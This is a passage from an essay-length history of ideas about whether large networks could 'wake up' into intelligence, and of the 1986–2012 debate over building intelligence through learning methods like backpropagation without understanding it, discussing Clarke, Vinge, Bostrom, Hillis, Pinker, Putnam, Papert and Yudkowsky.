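In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing suggested a threshold for thought by comparing a mind to an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor. Each atom that splits in a pile releases neutrons, which either split other atoms or escape through the surface. A larger pile has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share of neutrons escapes. Once each split causes more than one further split on average, the reaction grows. Turing asked whether a machine could respond to an idea in the same way, by producing more and more ideas, but he did not say what would determine how many new ideas each one produced.

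### Clarke's telephones and Heinlein's computer

In Arthur C. Clarke's short story "Dial F for Frankenstein", every telephone in the world rings on 1 December 1975. Sullivan (1997) summarises the story in *Re: Singularity*, a message to an internet mailing list. The telephone system and the computers, libraries and tracking systems connected to it reach "criticality", a term Clarke used as reactor engineers do, for a threshold, and acquire "a weird sort of consciousness".

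In Arthur C. Clarke's story "Dial F for Frankenstein", the world's telephone network wakes up after satellites join its exchanges together. The *New York Times*, quoted in History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"*, describes the network as acting like a newborn baby and causing chaos as it takes over financial, transport and military systems. History of Information dates the story's publication to 1961, Author Wars' *Dial F for Frankenstein* to 1964, and Sullivan to 1965.

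Clarke's engineers compare the switches in telephone exchanges to the neurons in a brain. Scientists made similar comparisons. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch called the brain a logical machine made of "some ten billion relays", each of which either sends a pulse or does not.

The real telephone system may have come close to that number. In a 1976 address for the telephone's centenary (printed as Clarke 1977, in *Communications in the Second Century of the Telephone*), he said there was about one telephone for every ten people. That is roughly 400 million telephones, so 25 switches for each would have made ten billion. The date in the story had passed a few months before the address, and nobody had noticed any sign that the network was thinking.

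Clarke probably never meant the date as a forecast. In the address, he treated the network as a tool for work, news and education, though he said a future pocket secretary might develop a personality of its own. He also described science fiction as an "early warning system" that often "exorcises" a future instead of predicting it. In his 1968 Playboy essay *The Mind of the Machine*, he did expect thinking machines, but he thought people would build them and the machines would then improve themselves.

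Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) is a novel about a revolt in a lunar colony in 2075. The colony's main computer, Mike, first calculates the paths of cargo ships, but the authorities keep giving it more work and connecting more hardware. The narrator says that a human brain has about 10<sup>10</sup> neurons, and that Mike woke up when it had more than one and a half times as many "neuristors", or artificial neurons. He adds that psychologists believe self-awareness appears automatically in any brain with enough connections.

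Heinlein's version is more plausible than Clarke's because Mike's makers designed it to answer questions from incomplete information, so it already did some of what a mind does before it passed the threshold. But that design also makes the story weaker support for the claim that size is enough, because it might explain Mike's waking better than the number of neuristors does.

### The global brain and a web that learned from its readers

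The British writer Peter Russell seriously proposed such a threshold in *The Awakening Earth* (1982), published in the United States as *The Global Brain*. He argued that about 10<sup>10</sup> atoms make a living cell and about 10<sup>10</sup> nerve cells make a self-conscious brain. From this he concluded that a planetary consciousness might emerge once telecommunications closely connected about 10<sup>10</sup> people.

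He also thought that the telecommunications network of 1975 was no more complex than a pea-sized piece of brain. He said its capacity was doubling every two and a half years, and at that rate it could match a whole brain by 2000. The arithmetic is roughly right. Ten doublings between 1975 and 2000 would multiply the capacity by 1,024, and a brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a pea one centimetre across.

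The pattern of 10<sup>10</sup>s is less convincing. A typical human cell has closer to 10<sup>14</sup> atoms, and a brain has about 86 billion neurons, most of them in the cerebellum, which seems to contribute little to consciousness. Even if the numbers had matched, Russell would have had only two examples to predict a third from. The world's population has not yet reached his threshold of ten billion people, so that part of the prediction remains untested.

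Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, credits Clarke's story as an inspiration, according to History of Information. He also compared the web's links to associations in the brain. In Time's *Tim Berners-Lee*, he explains that if he had brought lilac into his computer laboratory, a lilac bush might later remind a visitor of the laboratory. A web link connects two documents in a similar way, but someone has to write it and edit it, whereas a person forms associations through experience.

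*The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain* (1996), by Francis Heylighen and Johan Bollen of the Free University of Brussels, proposed a way to remove this difference. Links between pages would grow stronger with use, much as connections between neurons are thought to do, and each page would list its strongest links first.

When a reader goes from page A to page B and then to page C, the system adds a point to the link from A to B and to the link from B to C. It also gives part of a point to a direct link from A to C, even if no such link existed before, because the reader may have wanted to go straight to C. The reverse links, from B to A and from C to B, get a small bonus. If many readers take the same route, the link from A to C rises high enough for later readers to see it and skip B.

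Heylighen and Bollen tested the rules on a network of 150 common English nouns. The links were random at first, and volunteers moved from each word to the one that seemed most closely related among those offered. After about 4,000 choices, the strongest links from "knowledge" led to words such as "education" and "experience". Nobody had entered these associations directly, and the shortcut rule had added some that were missing from the starting links.

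This was real learning, and it addressed the main weakness of the telephone network, whose connections don't improve when people use them. But volunteers supplied every judgment of meaning, and the network combined their existing associations under rules that Heylighen and Bollen had written. It was therefore a grown intelligence, but a very limited one. A popular link may also become more popular because it is at the top of the list. The rules reward whatever readers choose, and readers of a real web may prefer an amusing page to an accurate one.

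### Vinge's second route

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and that events would then become impossible to foresee. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer at San Diego State University, said he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

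He listed four ways it might happen:

- People might develop computers that were "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
- Connections between people and computers might become so close that the users could reasonably be considered superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

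Vinge based his dates on steady improvements in computer hardware, which he thought the first three routes depended on. If he was wrong, he said, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work, and nothing would ever wake up. Processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s, but manufacturers put more processors on each chip, and total computing power kept growing.

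People who cite Vinge's second route often leave out the users. The original paper put them in brackets, but "Technological Singularity" (Vinge 1993), the version published in *Whole Earth Review*, removed the brackets and made them full participants. Vinge classed the internet as "intelligence amplification", the use of technology to extend human intelligence. He thought this would probably be much easier than building an artificial mind, because people already have the abilities that are hardest to engineer.

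Vinge's evidence was Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups. He thought the computer systems of 1993 would have collapsed under their own complexity if their administrators had not been able to use its "group mind". An administrator who posted a problem could get an answer within hours from another who had already solved it. In the symposium paper, Vinge said that progress with the internet might bring about the Singularity before anything else did. The magazine version left out both this claim and the remark about Usenet.

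### Kelly's planetary machine and Dyson's evolving network

In *We Are the Web* (2005), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, described all the world's connected computers as a single planetary machine. He estimated that the web had about a trillion links between pages and that a brain had about a hundred times as many connections between neurons. But the web was doubling in size every few years. If it doubled every two or three years, it would match the brain's number of connections between about 2018 and 2025.

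Kelly also wrote that when people tag a photograph or link one word to another, they teach the machine what things are called and how ideas are related. He reported that Hillis, who had complained in 1988 that a critical size explained nothing, now expected the first real AI to emerge from the worldwide network.

Kelly was partly right. Engineers later trained neural networks on huge numbers of pictures and pages from the web, so the people who had labelled the pictures or written the pages did help to teach machines. But the learning took place in programs designed for it, running on computers that companies had bought for the purpose, and not in the web itself.

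The historian of technology George Dyson made evolution central again in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997). The book takes its title from Butler's letter and recounts Barricelli's experiments. Dyson suspected that nature was "on the side of the machines". He argued that intelligence was evolving across the whole network of machines and people, and might operate on a scale that individuals could not perceive.

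In *Childhood's End*, an essay published on the website Edge in January 2019, Dyson argued that the most powerful computing systems were already beyond anyone's control. His example was a live traffic map. Drivers' phones report their speeds, the map shows where traffic is slow, and drivers who see it take other roads. Their choices change the traffic and therefore the map. He called such a system "analog", because the varying flow through it is what matters, and no single program contains its overall behaviour.

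The traffic map is a good example of weak emergence, because engineers can write every line of its software without knowing which streets will be crowded on Friday. That doesn't mean the system thinks. Its designers chose what to measure and what advice to give, drivers have their own destinations, and the company can switch off the service. Dyson's larger claim is also almost impossible to test. He allows that a network's intelligence might be too different from ours for us to recognise, so anyone who fails to find it could be looking on the wrong scale.

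### Why counting parts cannot settle the matter

In a 2013 interview with *Wired*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch estimated that the internet contained about ten billion computers, each with a couple of billion transistors, or at least 10<sup>19</sup> transistors in all. A brain has about 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the junctions through which neurons influence one another. By this count, the internet already had about 10,000 times as many transistors as a brain has synapses.

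Eight years earlier, Kelly had found it a hundred times smaller. The internet had grown since then, but most of the difference is because the two counted different things.

| Parts of the network | Parts of the brain | Size of the network compared with a brain |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>10</sup> computers | 8.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> neurons | about one-ninth |
| 10<sup>12</sup> web links (Kelly's estimate) | 10<sup>14</sup> synapses | one-hundredth |
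| 10<sup>19</sup> transistors (Koch's estimate) | 10<sup>15</sup> synapses | 10,000 times larger |
| 10<sup>19</sup> transistors | 8.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> neurons | over 100 million times larger |

Nobody has a good reason for choosing one row over another. A transistor is a simple switch, while a synapse changes in strength, which helps store what an animal has learned. *The Computer*, a set of notes on a fictional machine of 1961, shows the same problem on a smaller scale. The machine has about 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> "brain cell equivalents", some 2,000 times the notes' figure for neurons in a human brain, but the two are much closer if synapses are the unit.

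Experts also disagreed about how much computation a neuron performs. Vinge described a workshop held in August 1992 by Thinking Machines Corporation, the company Hillis had founded. Some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that each neuron did far more computation than people supposed, in which case computers might be short by a factor of ten billion.

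A simpler objection to Koch's comparison is that unplugging every network cable in the world would not change the number of transistors. Any threshold for a thinking network must therefore involve the connections. In Clarke's story, the satellites merge national networks much as extra links merge clusters of points into a giant component. But forming a giant component only makes it possible to send a message between almost any two points, and the real telephone system reached that stage long before 1975.

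### What networks do with messages

Ray Bradbury imagined a telephone network that could learn from its traffic. A poem in his story *Night Call, Collect*, reprinted in Bradbury (1998), describes wires that soak up billions of words, save their meaning, and one night call someone to speak. Real wires don't store what they carry. A telephone exchange connects two lines for the length of a call, then frees its switches for the next one, and the conversation doesn't change how the exchange handles later calls.

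The internet stores the data it carries only for a moment and does little with it. A computer cuts a message into packets, each marked with its destination. Machines called routers pass the packets along. Each router reads a packet's destination, looks up the best next step in a table, forwards the packet and deletes its copy. The receiving computer puts the packets in order and usually asks for any missing or damaged ones to be sent again. Engineers deliberately kept the middle of the network simple and left the complicated work to the computers at its edges.

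Telephone and internet companies do select among designs, as Butler would have expected, but they favour equipment that delivers messages quickly, cheaply and unchanged. A router that replaced a message with a better one would be faulty, and an engineer would repair it. This selection tends to remove any behaviour that might develop into thought. When a neural network is trained, each correction makes a better answer more likely next time, but a communication network has no comparable process for improving its reasoning.

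Networks can still behave in ways that nobody planned. On 27 October 1980, the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, became unusable for several hours. Its routers sent one another status messages numbered from 0 to 63, then starting again at 0. A router treated a message as newer than another if its number was up to 32 steps ahead in the cycle. Faulty hardware dropped bits from a message, and copies numbered 44, 40 and 8 began to circulate.

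Number 44 was four steps ahead of 40, number 40 was 32 steps ahead of 8, and number 8, counting past 63, was 28 steps ahead of 44. Each therefore counted as newer than one of the others. The routers kept replacing them and passing them on until they crowded out almost all other traffic. The failure was emergent, because it spread through the whole network and was not written into any router. A network without any selection for useful behaviour is likely to produce failures like this when its parts begin to influence one another in new ways.

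The best reply is that the internet includes the computers at its edges, which run search engines, trading programs and many other systems that do reward good results. This is true, but the people who built those programs supplied the rewards. If one of the programs became intelligent, its intelligence would be grown, not come from the size of the network. The same applies to networks of AI agents, in which each agent can solve problems before anyone connects it to the others.

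### Consciousness is a separate question

Clarke's network is both conscious and able to act, but a network can have one trait without the other. It might solve problems without any experience, like the machines in Eliot's parliament, or have some faint experience while only delivering mail. Koch takes the second possibility seriously, and said in the same interview that, on his version of panpsychism, it feels like something to be the internet.

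Koch's reason is *integrated information theory*, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004 and Koch has helped develop. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another in ways that would be lost if it were treated as separate pieces. A number called Φ (phi) measures this extent.

Two pairs of switches illustrate how Φ works. In the first pair, each switch keeps its own setting at every step. Separating them changes nothing, because neither affects the other, so Φ is zero. In the second pair, each switch takes the setting the other had one step earlier. After separation, neither switch's own state determines its next setting, so Φ is above zero, even though the pair is not intelligent. Conversely, a system in which signals travel only forwards, without loops, can perform very complicated calculations, yet its Φ is zero.

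Under integrated information theory, the internet could be conscious as a whole only if its physical parts influenced one another in loops, so that any division would change how the pieces worked. Its Φ would also have to be higher than that of any of its parts, because only the system with the highest Φ among overlapping systems is conscious. If a single computer scored higher, that computer would be conscious instead. If the network's users counted as parts, the whole would have to score higher than a human brain. Koch himself pointed out that computers on the internet exchange packets intermittently, whereas the brain's connections are permanent.

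Nobody can calculate whether the internet meets these conditions, because the calculation has to consider ways of dividing the system, and even 300 parts can be split in two in about 10<sup>90</sup> ways. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed in 2014 that the theory assigns enormous values of Φ to simple grids of logic gates that do nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted this result and argued that such a grid would be conscious, but most critics took the result as a reason to reject the theory.

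### Bostrom's missing ingredient and the years to 2030

Bostrom offered a better version of the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He considered the objection that machine intelligence is so hard for engineers to build that it could not plausibly arise by accident, and he replied that it need not be an accident. Over many years, people might improve search methods, ways of representing data, software agents and the rules for how those agents interact. The web might eventually have everything needed for superintelligence except one ingredient, which someone might then add.

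In Bostrom's version, the network's size matters because a new program could immediately use the computers, data and tools that others had already connected. A program that appeared on an isolated machine in 1960 would have had to wait for people to build them. The network would affect how quickly an intelligence became powerful, but it doesn't explain where the intelligence came from. Bostrom acknowledged that his scenario merges with the ordinary route of building AI on purpose. This makes it much more credible than Clarke's, but it no longer predicts an intelligence that nobody intended.

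The claim that a network with as many parts as a brain will wake up has failed, at least if waking up means doing something people could observe. The internet has more parts than a brain by several counts, and engineers who monitor its traffic have found no sign that it pursues aims of its own. Raising the threshold, or supposing that the network thinks without any visible effect, would only make the claim untestable. The claim that the internet is conscious cannot be tested until researchers agree on a theory of consciousness and can apply it to a system that large.

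The period Vinge predicted runs until 2030. Most of the progress since 1993 has come by his first route, from people trying to build intelligent computers. His second route is harder to judge because it includes the network's users, who are already intelligent. Long before computers existed, organisations did things that no individual could do, so the second route is interesting only if the network and its users become superhuman in a stronger sense than that.

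Two experiments suggest how to measure this. In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who discussed the position and voted on each move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and said he had never put so much effort into a game. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to work together to find a new proof of a difficult theorem. In 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 comments and found the main argument.

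The chess players did better than almost any of them could have done alone, but lost to the best individual. The mathematicians worked remarkably fast, but several were among the best in the world, and one of them might eventually have found the proof alone. Showing that a network and its users had woken up in Vinge's sense would require a wide range of problems that the group could solve but its best members could not solve alone, even with the same computers and plenty of time.

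## The dispute over building intelligence without understanding it, 1986–2012

Until the 1980s, researchers had no practical way to train the units in the middle of a neural network. In 1986 the psychologist David Rumelhart and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised *backpropagation*, a method for doing this that Paul Werbos had described in his 1974 doctoral thesis. It produced networks that represented the world in ways nobody had specified, and it revived the question of whether people could build intelligence without first understanding it.

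### How backpropagation works

A *hidden unit* lies between a network's input and its output. The trainer knows what the output should have been, but not what each hidden unit should have done. Backpropagation calculates how much a small change in each hidden unit would have changed the error.

An example network is a chain of one input, one hidden unit and one output. The input is 1. The hidden unit multiplies it by a weight of 2, and the output unit multiplies the result by a weight of 1, so the output is 2. If the correct output is 6, the squared error is 16, and its slope with respect to the output is 2 × (2 − 6) = −8. Multiplying −8 by the hidden unit's value, 2, gives −16, the slope for the second weight. To find the slope for the first weight, the program passes the −8 back through the second weight, multiplying it by 1, and then multiplies the result by the input, also 1, which gives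 −8.

The program then subtracts a hundredth of each weight's slope from that weight. The weights become 2.08 and 1.16, the output rises to 2.41, and the squared error falls from 16 to 12.9. In a larger network, a hidden unit may feed several outputs, and the program adds up the contributions passed back from each. One backward pass gives the slope for every weight, however many layers there are.

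The method needs units whose output changes smoothly, so Rumelhart and his colleagues replaced the sudden threshold of Rosenblatt's units with an S-shaped curve. This adds one step to the calculation at each unit, which is to multiply by the curve's slope. The curve also makes hidden layers useful, because layers that only multiply and add are equivalent to a single layer.

One of their demonstrations used two invented families, one English and one Italian, with twelve members each and identical family trees. Given a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "aunt", the network had to output the right relatives. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input showed that any two people were alike. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, the network got the other four right.

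The network had to represent the 24 people using a layer of only six hidden units. When the researchers examined the layer's weights, they found that one unit distinguished the English from the Italians, another tracked a person's generation, and another tracked the branch of the family. The network learned to encode generations without being explicitly given the concept, because a person's generation helps identify their relatives. A person's father, for instance, is always one generation up.

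### A network that learned the past tense

The case for explicit rules seemed strongest in language. Children learning English first use a few common past tenses correctly, such as "went". Later they say "goed" or "wented", and only gradually return to "went". They can also form the past tense of an invented verb, turning "rick" into "ricked", which they can't have memorised. Linguists concluded that a child at this stage has learned an unconscious rule.

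In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland tried to reproduce these stages in a network that contained no rule. They compared it to a honeycomb, whose regular pattern forms as balls of wax press on one another, though the wax contains no description of that pattern. Their paper appeared in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the 1986 collection that also described backpropagation, but their network had no hidden layer, and they trained it with Rosenblatt's perceptron procedure.

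They broke each verb into overlapping groups of three sounds, so "came" became start–k–a, k–a–m and a–m–end. With 35 sounds there are 42,875 possible groups, too many for the computers of the time, so each unit in the network stood for a broader feature, such as a vowel between two consonants of a certain type. The network had 460 input units for the verb and 460 output units for its past tense. Connecting every input to every output took 211,600 weights, all starting at zero.

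Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network with ten passes through ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. They then added 410 verbs, 334 of them regular, and ran another 190 passes through all 420. The network did well on the common irregular verbs until they added the new ones, then suddenly got worse. For about twenty passes, the combined strength of forms such as "gived" and "gaved" exceeded that of the correct forms. By the end, the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

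Researchers tested the network on 86 rarer verbs that were not in its training data. It produced "wept" and "clung", but also "digged" and "catched". For 48 of the 72 regular verbs, its only strong answer was the correct one. It had no strong answer for six others, including "jump". For the remaining 18, it gave either a wrong form, such as "membled" for "mailed", or several competing forms.

### The case for rules

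The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince called the network a tour de force, then attacked it in a very long paper, *On Language and Connectionism*. They objected that it could not represent some words, because it recorded which groups of three sounds a word contained but not how often each group occurred. In Oykangand, an Australian language, "algal" and "algalgal" are different words that contain the same groups. Yet the network could learn rules that no human language has, such as reversing the sounds of every word. A theory of how children learn language should help explain why such rules don't occur.

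Pinker and Prince's objection to the three stages was more damaging. The network's performance dropped because Rumelhart and McClelland had switched it from mostly irregular to mostly regular verbs after the tenth pass. Rumelhart and McClelland admitted that this exaggerated what happens to a child, but pointed out that children's vocabularies do grow explosively at some point. Pinker and Prince replied that the *proportion* of regular verbs that children use does not jump in the same way. If so, the network's stages came from its training schedule.

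Pinker and Prince also distinguished several things a successful network might show. It might show that networks could replace rules altogether, in which case someone could build a machine that used language without discovering the rules. Or it might show that the rules were still the correct description and the network was the hardware that carried them out. A builder would then probably have to know the rules to connect the network properly. In intermediate cases, networks would lead researchers to new kinds of rules. Pinker and Prince thought the evidence from the past tense favoured rules.

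After 25 years of argument, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear who had won, although the network's main ideas had spread through the study of language. McClelland and Patterson argued that children would acquire the regular past tense suddenly if they were learning a rule, but that they acquire it gradually, as a network does. It is clearer that a network can learn the past tense. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a modern network with hidden layers on English verbs, and it learned regular and irregular forms almost perfectly. Most of the failures of 1986 therefore came from the crude encoding and the single layer of weights. Researchers still dispute whether children learn these forms the same way.

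### Hillis's case for a little understanding

When Danny Hillis wrote his essay for the Winter 1988 issue of *Daedalus*, titled *Artificial Intelligence*, his company was building and selling the Connection Machine, a computer with up to 65,536 small processors working at once. He wanted to know what such a machine would need in order to think.

Hillis called the idea of a critical size seductive. He argued that it stays popular, even though it doesn't help anyone build an intelligent machine, because it provides "a reassuring fog in which to hide the soul". People who dislike mechanical explanations of the mind can use it to accept that thought is physical while still believing that nobody will ever analyse it.

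He still allowed that a builder might not need to understand everything, and gave the flow of water or air as an example. Except in simple cases, nobody can solve the equations that describe it. But a parallel computer can simulate billions of identical particles that all move at the same speed along a hexagonal grid and bounce off one another like billiard balls. Real molecules do not behave this way, yet the simulated fluid forms whirlpools and becomes turbulent as a real one does, even if the programmer has no theory of whirlpools.

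However, the programmers were physicists who knew a lot about fluids. They knew that the number of particles and their total energy had to stay the same, and that they could leave out most other details of molecules. Hillis therefore took a middle position: "Even a little understanding could go a long way".

His own evolved sorting programs were a second example, and they showed a drawback of this approach. He had written the simulation that bred them, but he did not understand in detail how they worked. He admitted that if the simulation had failed to produce a working program, he would have had very little idea how to fix it.

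Hillis guessed that an emergent system would not be intelligent by itself. He compared it to the first stage in the physicist Freeman Dyson's theory of the origin of life, in which drops of oil absorbed chemicals, grew and split. DNA later infected the drops as a parasite, and the two came to depend on each other. An artificial mind would likewise start as a "metabolic substrate", like the apes in Hillis's story before the songs reached them. It would then have to be "inoculated with human knowledge", which would be tricky because the mind, like a child, could pick up bad ideas as well as good ones. The result would be a human intelligence living in an artificial mind. Hillis called this a dream and said that hope drove him more than the likelihood of success.

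Language models are closer to Hillis's dream than to most forecasts of the period. They get their knowledge from human writing and pick up its errors and prejudices too. But Hillis imagined building the substrate first and teaching it afterwards, whereas training on human text gives a model its knowledge and its way of processing knowledge at the same time.

In *Close to the Singularity*, a chapter in a 1995 book of interviews, Hillis said he had once naively believed that conventional engineering could produce each piece of intelligence separately. He now thought this would take 300 years. One team would build a "vision box", split it into boxes for depth and colour, and split those again, until tens of thousands of people were working on parts that had to fit together. He doubted that the brain divides so neatly, and he put his hopes in evolving programs instead.

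He considered the objection that nobody should let a program they don't understand fly an aeroplane, and replied that passengers already trust a human pilot, whose brain also came from evolution. But much of that trust comes from airlines' long experience with human pilots and from the pilot's own wish to land safely, which the comparison leaves out.

### A billion bits, compared with language models

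Hillis estimated that an intelligent machine would need about 10<sup>9</sup> bits of storage to hold the knowledge a person acquires, stored as compactly as possible. He began with experiments on memorising random syllables, which suggest that people learn less than 100 bits per second. Someone who learned 100 bits per second for 16 hours a day and forgot nothing would have about 42 billion bits after twenty years.

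That was an upper limit. Hillis knew of no evidence that people commit more than a few bits per second to long-term memory, and 10<sup>9</sup> bits is about 2.4 bits for every waking second of those twenty years. His margin of a factor of 100 either way gives a range of 10 million to 100 billion bits.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues later measured how much a language model can store in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025). They trained small models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 symbols chosen from 2,048, so each symbol held 11 bits and the sequence held 704. They then calculated how many bits were still needed to specify the sequences using the trained model's predictions. The reduction in bits is the amount the model has stored.

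The models stored small collections completely, but the amount stored levelled off as the collections grew. A model with 6.86 million parameters (its adjustable numbers) reached a limit of about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 sequences. Morris and colleagues put the overall capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. These figures are lower limits, because training may not find the best parameter values.

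At 3.6 bits per parameter, Hillis's 10<sup>9</sup> bits would need about 280 million parameters, and his full range would need 2.8 million to 28 billion. The conversion is uncertain because estimates of bits per parameter differ. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites the figure of 3.6 as well as earlier estimates of about 2, which came from models trained on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 from experiments modelled on those of Morris and colleagues. The table applies all three figures to two sizes of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and to GPT-3, from 2020.

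| Model | Parameters | Capacity at 0.8 bits each | At 2 bits | At 3.6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.1 billion bits | 0.25 billion | 0.45 billion |
| Largest GPT-2 | 1.56 billion | 1.2 billion bits | 3.1 billion | 5.6 billion |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 140 billion bits | 350 billion | 630 billion |

Hillis's central figure of one billion bits is within the range of GPT-2 model sizes, and GPT-3 is above the top of his range on every conversion from parameters to bits. GPT-2 had about as much storage as he specified but not humanlike intelligence, since it could write fluent paragraphs and then contradict itself a few lines later. This does not refute Hillis, because he gave the number only as a requirement. GPT-3's greater size does not refute him either, because it was trained on text about far more subjects than any person knows.

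The comparison also mixes different kinds of information. Hillis left out what he called inherited intelligence, the framework a person is born with for interpreting what he learns. A language model starts with random weights and has to store its framework in the same parameters as its facts. Ordinary text also doesn't behave like random sequences. Morris and colleagues found that when a collection of text became too large for a model to memorise, the model began to learn general patterns it could reuse, and a count of bits can't measure how good those patterns are.

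Hillis also estimated the speed required. He assumed that a practical machine would store its knowledge at 10% efficiency, so 10<sup>9</sup> bits would take up 10<sup>10</sup>, and that it would have to read much of this several times a second. That gave about 10<sup>11</sup> bits per second. Ordinary computers of 1988 managed between 10<sup>6</sup> and 10<sup>8</sup>, while the largest Connection Machine reached the target. In *Intelligence as an Emergent Phenomenon*, an undated lecture on the essay, Yaeger calculated that common desktop computers had almost reached it too. Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022 for training and running AI, reads its memory more than 200 times faster than Hillis required. By his standards, builders had enough storage and speed for years, but no good way to fill the storage.

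### Putnam's tinker and Papert's quicksand

In the same issue of *Daedalus*, Seymour Papert and the Harvard philosopher Hilary Putnam each wrote an essay giving reasons to doubt that a simple method could produce a mind, though neither was replying to Hillis.

In *Much Ado About Not Very Much*, Putnam borrowed the biologist François Jacob's comparison of evolution to a tinker who tries spare parts, such as a bicycle wheel, in other devices and occasionally finds that one works. If human intelligence grew this way, it may consist of billions of separate tricks with no master program behind them. AI would then be "one damned thing after another", and there might be too many tricks for anyone to reproduce.

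Putnam's best example of learning from experience came from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. As far as anyone knew, nobody who had entered Emerson Hall at Harvard could speak Inuit. A naive learner might conclude that an Inuit speaker who enters the building will lose the language. No child would make this mistake. Goodman attributed this to a conflict with a better-established generalisation, that people do not lose a language by going somewhere new. Putnam doubted that children had ever compared the evidence for the two generalisations. They seem to rely on background knowledge, some of which may be innate.

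Putnam saw two ways to give a machine such knowledge. Researchers could write it all down, which would take generations and probably produce something unimaginative. Or they could build a machine that learned as a child does, through language and life among people. He thought only the second project deserved the name "artificial intelligence". It would need a learning method that worked on any topic, and he knew of nobody with an interesting idea of how one might work. He said *Daedalus* should publish an issue on AI when someone had such an idea.

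Putnam chose the right project but was wrong about how far away it was. Backpropagation was already in print, and it became the core of a method that works on many topics. Language models have since picked up a great deal of background knowledge that nobody wrote down as rules, but they have not learned it as a child does. GPT-3's training covered about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while a child hears perhaps 100 million words in the first ten years. Putnam may therefore still be right in his suspicion that people start with a great deal built in.

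Papert doubted the networks themselves. In the essay reproduced on Daily Papert, he examined a network from the 1986 collection that had learned XOR, a task that had troubled the perceptron. The network needed 2,232 training examples, although XOR has only four possible inputs. Papert regarded XOR as two lessons, saying yes to one-zero and saying yes to zero-one. Each is easy to learn alone, but they interfere when the same weights must hold both. He and Minsky had proved that in some cases combining tasks can multiply the difficulty by an arbitrarily large factor.

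The other celebrated demonstrations were also tiny. No theory showed that the methods would work on problems of realistic size, and Papert warned that the whole movement might rest "on quicksand". He credited the revival mainly to a change in intellectual fashion, because the demonstrations ran on small computers and could have been done in 1970. His warning was reasonable given the evidence in 1988, but he was wrong to expect networks to scale very badly.

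Another of his objections has held up better. A biologist who discovered how life began would still not know how tigers got their stripes. Similarly, we can know that a network learns by adjusting its weights without knowing how it recognises a face or follows an argument.

### Minsky's agents and Yudkowsky's empty word

Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* (1986) shares the premise of those who hoped for emergence, that a mind consists of parts with no minds of their own. Minsky called these parts agents, though they are far simpler than the AI systems now called by that name. In his example of a child stacking blocks, an agent called Builder switches on Begin, Add and End. Add uses Find to locate a block, Get to pick it up and Put to place it on the tower, though none of these agents understands what a tower is.

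Minsky wrote that such agents produce intelligence only when they are joined "in certain very special ways". A thousand copies of the agent Find would not build anything, so having many parts cannot make up for arranging them badly. He made the same point with a wooden box, which can hold a mouse although none of its six boards could do so alone. The box works because each board blocks one direction of escape, though someone who found this mysterious might call it emergent.

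The word "emergence" was fashionable nonetheless. In *Keynote Address, NECC June 1991*, Papert told teachers that new thinking in AI centred on ideas like "emergence, chaos, interactivity, self organization".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked this habit in an August 2007 essay, "The Futility of Emergence". He proposed deleting the word "emergent" and seeing what was lost. "Intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" becomes "Intelligence is a product of neurons firing", which leads to the same predictions. Replacing "emergent" with "magical" doesn't change the predictions either. Yudkowsky did not object to saying that something emerges from a particular mechanism, as long as the speaker describes the mechanism.

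His argument applies to most, but not all, popular uses of the word. In Bedau's sense, the word conveys that nobody can get the result without simulating the system, but not what the simulation will produce.

Three months later, Yudkowsky made a different argument in "Artificial Addition". He imagined a world in which nobody understands addition. Its experts build calculators by entering facts one at a time, such as "seven plus six is thirteen", and the machines fail on any sum that nobody has entered. Some experts want to enter more facts. Others want the machine to learn sums by reading, to evolve an adding program, to copy the circuits of the brain, or to wait until computers are as powerful as brains. Yudkowsky thought they were all trying to get around their ignorance of what addition is. Someone who understood it could write a short procedure that adds any two numbers.

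The parable is persuasive only if intelligence, like addition, rests on a short principle that someone could discover. If Putnam's tinker built intelligence, there may be no such principle. Some of the methods the parable ridicules also work for addition itself. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a small network that had learned, purely from examples, a form of addition in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. It used a method based on rotation around a circle, which its makers had not given it and the researchers worked out only afterwards.

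Yudkowsky's two essays therefore support different claims. The first is that the word "emergence" does not explain anything, and the second is that people are unlikely to build an intelligence before they understand it. A person can accept the first and reject the second. Saying that beer emerges from barley and water explains nothing, but people brewed it for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast did. Yudkowsky accepted that natural selection had produced human minds without understanding anything, so he was not claiming that intelligence could not be produced without understanding.

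### Computing power and the bitter lesson

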